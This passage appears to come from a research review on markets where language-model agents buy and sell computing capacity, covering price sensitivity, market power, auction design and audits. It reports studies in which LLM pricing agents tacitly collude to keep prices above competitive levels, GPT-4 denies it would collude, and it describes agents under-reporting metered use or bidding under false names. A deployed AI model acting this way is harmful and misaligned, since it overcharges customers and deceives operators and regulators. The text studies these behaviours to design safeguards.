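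In one setting, 55 percent of drivers took the toll road. Sun and Li then added a third road that was slower and more expensive. Almost nobody took it, but the share on the original toll road rose to 66 percent. People show a similar "decoy effect", and Sun and Li had asked the model to imitate people. An operator can therefore see demand change when the list of options changes, even if the price stays the same.

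The toll never changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rising toll would have kept traffic within a limit. It does show the value of gradual adjustment. When the model set the traffic shares directly, they swung back and forth for the whole simulation, but under the fixed rule they settled within about 20 days. An operator could get some of the same benefit by restricting how quickly each agent may change its use.

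*LLM Economist* (2025) also applies taxes to model-driven agents. Its simulated workers adjust their hours in response to an income tax that another language model sets, but they do not share a limited resource.

### How models react to a price

Most other evidence comes from single agents that face fixed prices. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that price differences moved people's choices by 9.4 percentage points, while prices, ratings and similar cues moved agents' choices in shopping tests by more than 90 points in some cases. When two products had the same rating, the agents chose almost entirely by price.

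The shape of the response to price also differs between models. *PriceBench* (2026) tested agents that book travel for a user. For GPT-5.4, an option's appeal fell steadily as its price rose. For two small models, price made no difference up to about $200, but options above that lost their appeal. GPT-5.4 Nano preferred options priced slightly above the cheapest, perhaps because it treated a very low price as a sign of poor quality. A price update rule would work poorly for a population of agents like the two small models, which would not react until the price passed the threshold and might then react all at once.

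These strong reactions seem inconsistent with the behavior of the agents in EcoAgent-Bench, which barely adjusted to their budgets. One explanation is that models attend to a price when comparing options on a list but lose track of it while working. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) offers evidence for this. Its agent sees 60 problems of eight kinds and can buy a limited number of tools, each of which solves every later problem of one kind. Three kinds are common and five are rare, so it is better to wait until a kind has come up more than once before buying its tool.

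Wang and Xu presented this choice to Claude Haiku 4.5 in two ways. In the abstract version, the agent keeps or passes on coloured balls. In the coding version, it has to write code for any tool it wants, although the code's quality doesn't affect the score. The agent earns one point for each problem solved. With a limit of three tools, when the charge for a tool rose from 0 to 24 points, the chance that the agent bought one at first sight fell from 23 to 6 percent in the abstract version but stayed at 97 to 99 percent in the coding version.

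Even in the abstract version, the agent showed less restraint than these figures suggest. Hardly any tool earns back a charge of 24 points, but when the agent could buy only one tool, it bought one in every run, and the tool earned back an average of 13.5 points. The higher charge made the agent pickier about which tool to buy but did not stop it from buying, and staying within a capacity limit depends on how much is bought.

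Training agents may work better than just stating a price. *MeterRouter* (2026) describes a program that decides which language model handles each question. The researchers trained it on the same questions at three prices for one of the models. Afterwards, it chose that model first for 92 percent of questions at a tenth of the normal price, 23 percent at the normal price and none at ten times the price. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), agents that bid for the right to speak learned to stay silent more often when their token budget was small. A company that runs its own agents could train them this way, though many copies of one router would need a small step size.

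In *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System*, El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl (2025) had three open models schedule household appliances using real Austrian electricity prices published a day ahead. The models' performance varied widely. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) points out that testing on a single day does not show whether such agents could handle more volatile prices or longer use.

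In these tests, the agents' combined use never moved the price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) studies markets where the agents' own trading does move it, repeating classic experiments in which buyers and sellers call out offers until they agree. Human traders in such markets usually get close to the price at which supply equals demand. Markets of language-model agents approached it more slowly or not at all, and so produced less value from the same goods. Behaviour differed widely between model families, and between buyers and sellers.

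Agents in that kind of market have to judge what others will accept, and they seem to do this poorly. In *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?* (2025), agents estimated how many others would join a service that is more useful the more people join. When they had no record of earlier rounds, their estimates did not fall as the price rose. Agents have less to judge when the operator sets and announces the price, because a price-taker needs to know only what the resource is worth to its own task. It remains largely untested whether groups of language-model agents would act as price-takers or try to outguess one another, as they did on the two roads.

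## Bid manipulation and collusion by software agents

An agent that buys a large share of a resource can move the price by itself without making a false statement, but agents with small shares can move it only by acting together. Economists call such joint behavior collusion when it keeps prices or bids at levels that benefit the group at others' expense, even if no one agreed to it.

### One large buyer

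In the two-agent example, the agents value x units at 6 ln(1+x) and 3 ln(1+x), share a capacity of 4 and act as price-takers. Now suppose the first agent instead takes its own effect on the price into account. If it asks for x units, the price settles where the second agent wants the remaining 4 − x, which is at 3/(5 − x). The first agent's value minus its bill is then

6 ln(1 + x) − 3x/(5 − x),

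which is highest when it asks for about 2.18 units.

| | Both are price-takers | First agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| First agent's use | 3.00 | 2.18 |
| Second agent's use | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| First agent's net gain | 3.82 | 4.62 |
| Second agent's net gain | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| Operator's revenue | 6.00 | 4.26 |
| Total value | 10.40 | 10.05 |

Total use still equals the limit, and total value falls by only about 3 percent. The second agent also gains, so it has no reason to object. The operator loses revenue and gets a misleading signal about whether to add capacity. A little more capacity, used well, would add 1.5 in value per unit, but buying it at 1.20 looks wasteful when the market price is 1.06. The Californian utility PG&E used the same tactic in its day-ahead purchases.

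A minimum price of 1.5 would remove the first agent's incentive to ask for less, because doing so would no longer make its remaining units cheaper. But the operator would have to know the correct price in advance, and the minimum would leave capacity idle whenever demand fell.

### How much value large buyers can destroy

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, calculated the worst possible loss under a simple rule. Each user names a payment, and the operator divides the capacity in proportion to the payments. The price per unit is therefore the sum of all payments divided by the capacity. If users are price-takers, this rule produces the highest total value. If they anticipate their effect on the price, each one buys until

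value of one more unit × (1 − own share of capacity) = price.

A user with half the capacity bids as if another unit were worth only half its true value, while a user with a thousandth of the capacity is almost a price-taker. If both agents in the example bid this way, they use 2.41 and 1.59 units. The price falls to 0.70, less than half its correct level, but total value is only 1.7 percent below the maximum.

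Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the loss never exceeds 25 percent. In the worst case, the capacity is 1, one user values it at 1 per unit, and many tiny users value it at about 0.5 per unit. Allocating everything to the first user would give a total value of 1. But once that user has half the capacity, it acts as if more were worth only 0.5 per unit, so it stops buying. The tiny users take the other half, and the total value is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

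The proof assumes that each extra unit is worth no more than the one before, which excludes all-or-nothing jobs. It also applies only at a Nash equilibrium, where no user can gain by changing only its own bid, so it does not cover groups that bid together or prices that are still moving. Under these conditions, the 25 percent bound also holds for users who need several resources at once and bid for each separately. In a sequel, also called *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005) found a worst-case efficiency loss of 34 percent when the operator can expand supply at a cost. This loss approaches 25 percent as the supply limit becomes hard.

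These bounds do not protect the operator's revenue. When both agents in the example hold back, it falls from 6 to 2.79.

### When manipulation breaks the limit

An agent that falsifies its metered use can push total use past the capacity limit. Holding back demand does not threaten the limit, and neither does collusion among sellers, which raises the price and leaves capacity idle. Collusion among buyers lowers the price and gives some of the capacity to the wrong agents, but total use can stay at the limit.

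Suppose the first agent reports only half of what it uses, and both agents are otherwise price-takers. The first agent then pays half price for every unit. The price update rule settles at about 1.64, where the second agent uses 0.83 units and the first reports 3.17. The reports add up to 4, so the price stops rising. But the first agent uses 6.33 units, which brings total use to 7.17. An operator can prevent this by metering use at the processor or network link instead of trusting the agents' reports.

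### Why sellers might not undercut each other

Collusion lasts only if each seller resists the temptation to charge slightly less and take the others' customers. In a simulated market with four sellers in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), each seller earns 0.08 per period at the competitive price, where none can gain by changing its own price alone. Each earns 0.20 at the price a single owner of all four would choose. A seller that undercuts the others at that point earns 0.34.

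A seller that cuts its price therefore gains 0.14 at once, but loses 0.12 in every later period if the others respond by competing from then on. The cut is not worthwhile for a seller that values profit in the next period at more than about 54 percent of the same profit now.

Learning programs can reach high prices without being told to cooperate. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had programs compete using Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much each price will earn in the long run. The programs' prices settled above the competitive level, and when one program cut its price, the other punished it with lower prices before returning to the high price.

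Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad and colleagues, whose study Lee summarises, examined German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, their margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This pattern suggests that competition weakened, because a lone adopter should also have gained if the software had simply been better at setting prices.

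### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether ready-made language models would also keep prices high. Two GPT-4 agents sold similar products for 300 periods, and each unit cost them 1. The competitive price was 1.47, and the monopoly price, which would maximise their joint profit, was 1.92. Each agent received prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written in the previous period. The agents could not exchange messages and did not know the demand formula.

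Both versions of the instructions told the agents to maximise long-run profit. One repeated that they should not undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs of each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was 1.69 with the version that mentioned charging less and substantially higher with the other, sometimes above the monopoly price.

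Such prices would leave processors idle if the sellers were data centres. Under the experiment's demand formula, customers buy about 23 percent less at the monopoly price than at the competitive price.

The researchers tested whether concern about price wars kept prices up by resetting finished runs to an early period and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged about 0.04 more on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. These effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices. Retaliation was also mild. Even under the instructions that led to higher prices, an agent typically cut its price by about 0.01 in the period after the other agent cut its price by 0.10.

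The result also holds for a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that had produced the higher prices, and the average price was 1.79.

### Markets with different models

Lee ran a similar market with four sellers and inexpensive models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The last column of the table shows profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 100 percent is the monopoly level.

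| Sellers | Average price | Profit on this scale |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers were not competing, and their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, leaving both sellers and customers worse off. In four of the twenty Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, which every Gemini agent happened to choose as its opening price.

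Mixing models had no consistent effect. The market with Gemini and Claude was the most profitable of the eleven combinations, while the one with all four models was close to competitive. Each combination had only 20 runs, and none of the seven differences between mixed markets and their single-model counterparts remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Lee also found that Gemini, which tended to keep prices high, earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers that slightly undercut it. A regulator that looked only for the seller raising prices could therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

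### Is the collusion fragile?

Keppo, Li and colleagues argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that differences between real sellers would undermine collusion. They ran each condition ten times, using a small open model based on DeepSeek-R1. Two identical sellers that took future profit into account charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. The difference fell to 10 percent when one seller considered only current profit, and to 7 percent when one had no access to the other's past prices. A language model paired with a Q-learning program charged only 2 to 8 percent more than the competitive price. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's price.

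Keppo and colleagues also report that prices are only 3 percent above the competitive level with five sellers. However, they measure every case against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower when there are more sellers, and the study's demand formula gives a different picture:

| Sellers | Average price | Reported excess | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Excess over that price |
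|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

By this measure, four sellers overcharged about as much as two. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a three-seller market. Adding sellers did slow the collusion, and with five sellers, prices had not converged after 1,000 periods.

Another reason for doubt is that most ordinary learning programs end up competing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven of them in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of the 21 pairings that did not include one particular algorithm, 20 reached the competitive range within 10 million periods. But pairs that learned only from their own results took a median of about 600,000 periods, more than a year at one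 price per minute, and customers could overpay during that time.

Most of these laboratory experiments also don't let agents talk to each other, and communication could make collusion easier. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, a 2025 study in which language models both bought and sold, found that sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages.

### Hiding prices and changing partners

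An operator can make retaliation harder by hiding each seller's offers from the others. In Keppo and colleagues' model, a price cut is not worthwhile if the seller's patience, meaning the value it puts on the next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least

gain from the cut / (gain from the cut + ρ × later loss per period),

where ρ is the chance that a rival notices the cut. With the gain of 0.14 and loss of 0.12 in Lee's market, the required patience rises from 54 to 70 percent if rivals notice only half the time. Delay has a similar effect. If rivals always notice but need three periods to respond, the required patience is about 81 percent.

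How an agent receives information also affects its pricing. Bichler and colleagues found that language models could sustain high prices when they set a price every period using a full record that included rivals' prices. Models that received only a summary and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 or 50 periods moved toward competition when they faced copies of themselves. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding prices. When only one of two agents could see its rival's prices, that agent sometimes set a high price and the other learned to charge just below it.

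Hiding rivals' prices may not keep prices down if high prices don't depend on retaliation. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) studied Q-learning agents that either kept the same rival throughout or changed rivals at random. Keeping the same rival raised average profit by 27 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels, and profits were higher in all twenty comparisons. When rivals' prices were hidden, agents could not respond to a price cut, but lasting pairs still earned more than changing ones. At the end of training, the difference in profit was clear when prices were hidden but no longer detectable when they were visible.

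A possible explanation is that agents that always meet learn from the same events. When one tries a high price, the other also earns more, whatever it was charging, so both may overestimate how profitable the prices they were using are. Arslan and colleagues found some support for this but did not establish it.

A platform that matches buyers or sellers could therefore change the pairings regularly. In a further test, one permanent rival raised profits by 23 percent of the gap, while about three raised them by 5 percent, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Among language models, two Qwen models showed the effect when rivals' prices were hidden, but a Mistral model and an OLMo model did not.

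### Warnings, damages and new sellers

Telling agents not to collude is the simplest remedy, but it works poorly. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in place of GPT-4. Collusion was weaker, but 76 percent of runs still ended above the competitive price under the instructions that had led GPT-4 to charge more. Adding a warning to the instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level.

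In *Institutional AI* (2026), agents chose how much of two goods to sell. Language models can divide such a market by each specialising in one good. According to Lee's summary, forbidding collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. Fish and colleagues tested a different instruction, telling agents that earlier profit was better than later profit, which should make retaliation less of a deterrent. The average price barely changed, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes.

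Garra had more success with penalties that grew with the overcharge. When the simulation subtracted expected damages from sellers' profits, prices came close to the competitive level. If a regulator catches one overcharge in three and demands three times the amount, the expected penalty equals the whole overcharge. A fixed fine works less well because a seller that already risks the fine faces no larger penalty for raising its price further.

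To calculate damages, the regulator must know the competitive price. Garra could calculate it from the simulation's demand formula, but estimating it can be difficult and contentious, as it was in California.

Adding a seller that set its prices at random worked even better in Garra's test. The other sellers' prices fell below the competitive level calculated for a market with such a seller. A cluster operator could try something similar by selling some of its own processors independently, although setting their price at random would not be sensible.

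### Buyers that hold prices down

Small buyers can also gain by bidding low together. Suppose there are a thousand copies of each agent in the two-agent example and 4,000 units of capacity. If the thousand agents of the first type each ask for 2.18 units, the price falls from 1.5 to 1.06 and each one's net gain rises from 3.82 to 4.62, as the single large buyer's did.

At a price of 1.06, an agent that stopped holding back while the others continued would want 4.64 units and gain 5.44, which is more than it would gain by holding back. If enough agents did this, the price would return to 1.5. But agents that run on the same model with the same instructions might all hold back without any agreement.

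Fish and colleagues tested two GPT-4 bidders in repeated auctions where the winner paid its own bid. Both valued the item equally, so competition should have pushed their bids up to its full value. Bids roughly reached that level when the instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often. When the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder earned an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value, leaving the seller with about 77 percent.

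An owner who tells an agent to save money could produce the same effect by accident. But the experiment had only two bidders and 12 runs of each version, and GPT-4 is an old model, so the result is weak evidence that thousands of agents bidding for computing time would hold prices down.

### Truthful auctions and false names

The auction that Lovén and colleagues analysed discourages exaggerated bids by charging each winner the value that others lose because it won. This protection fails if one owner can bid under several names.

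Suppose a processor and a data link are for sale. Agents A and B each need both, and A values the pair at $10 while B values it at $6. With honest bids, A wins and pays $6. Now suppose B registers under two names and bids $10 for the processor under one and $10 for the link under the other. These bids total $20, which beats A's $10, so they win. If either were removed, the best remaining outcome would still be worth $10 to the other bidders. Neither winning bid therefore reduces what the others get, so B pays nothing for either. B gets the pair although A values it more. Two separate agents that each needed one item could agree to make the same bids.

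The proportional rule that Johari and Tsitsiklis studied does not reward false names in this way. An owner that splits its payment among ten names gets the same total share as it would under one. An operator that cannot verify who is bidding may therefore prefer this rule to a truthful auction, even though it loses some efficiency when large buyers hold back. The theory shows that this loss is bounded.

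An owner can also use false names to multiply anything the operator gives to each agent, such as an equal budget or a per-minute allowance. Cryptographic keys like those Cloudflare uses for crawlers don't prevent this by themselves, because one owner could register a hundred agents. The operator needs to link every agent to a verified customer and apply budgets and caps to the customer rather than to each agent.

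### What an audit can detect

Asking an agent whether it will collude is not a useful test. GPT-4 told Fish and colleagues that it would not. Looking for retaliation can also mislead. Arslan and colleagues found that, when rivals' prices were visible, a third to a half of the apparent punishment was just how any competing seller would respond to a lower price. In the markets with hidden prices, retaliation was impossible, so a test for it would have found nothing. Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers also rarely retaliated once their prices had settled, lowering them only about one time in five after a rival undercut them.

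An alternative is to check whether agents keep passing up easy profits. A seller in Lee's market that earns 0.20 when it could earn 0.34 by cutting its price is either colluding or making a mistake. Arslan and colleagues report that such a check flags most of the high prices that a search for punishment would miss. Competition law generally requires an agreement between firms, but a platform could use the check to decide which agents to investigate, whatever the cause of the high prices.

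The same check could flag the thousand buyers in the example, because each gives up 0.82 by staying with the group. The auditor would need a good estimate of what the capacity is worth to those buyers, which an operator usually lacks. The check would not flag the single large buyer, because asking for less is already its most profitable choice. An operator could limit that buyer's influence by setting a minimum price or capping how much of the capacity one customer may buy.
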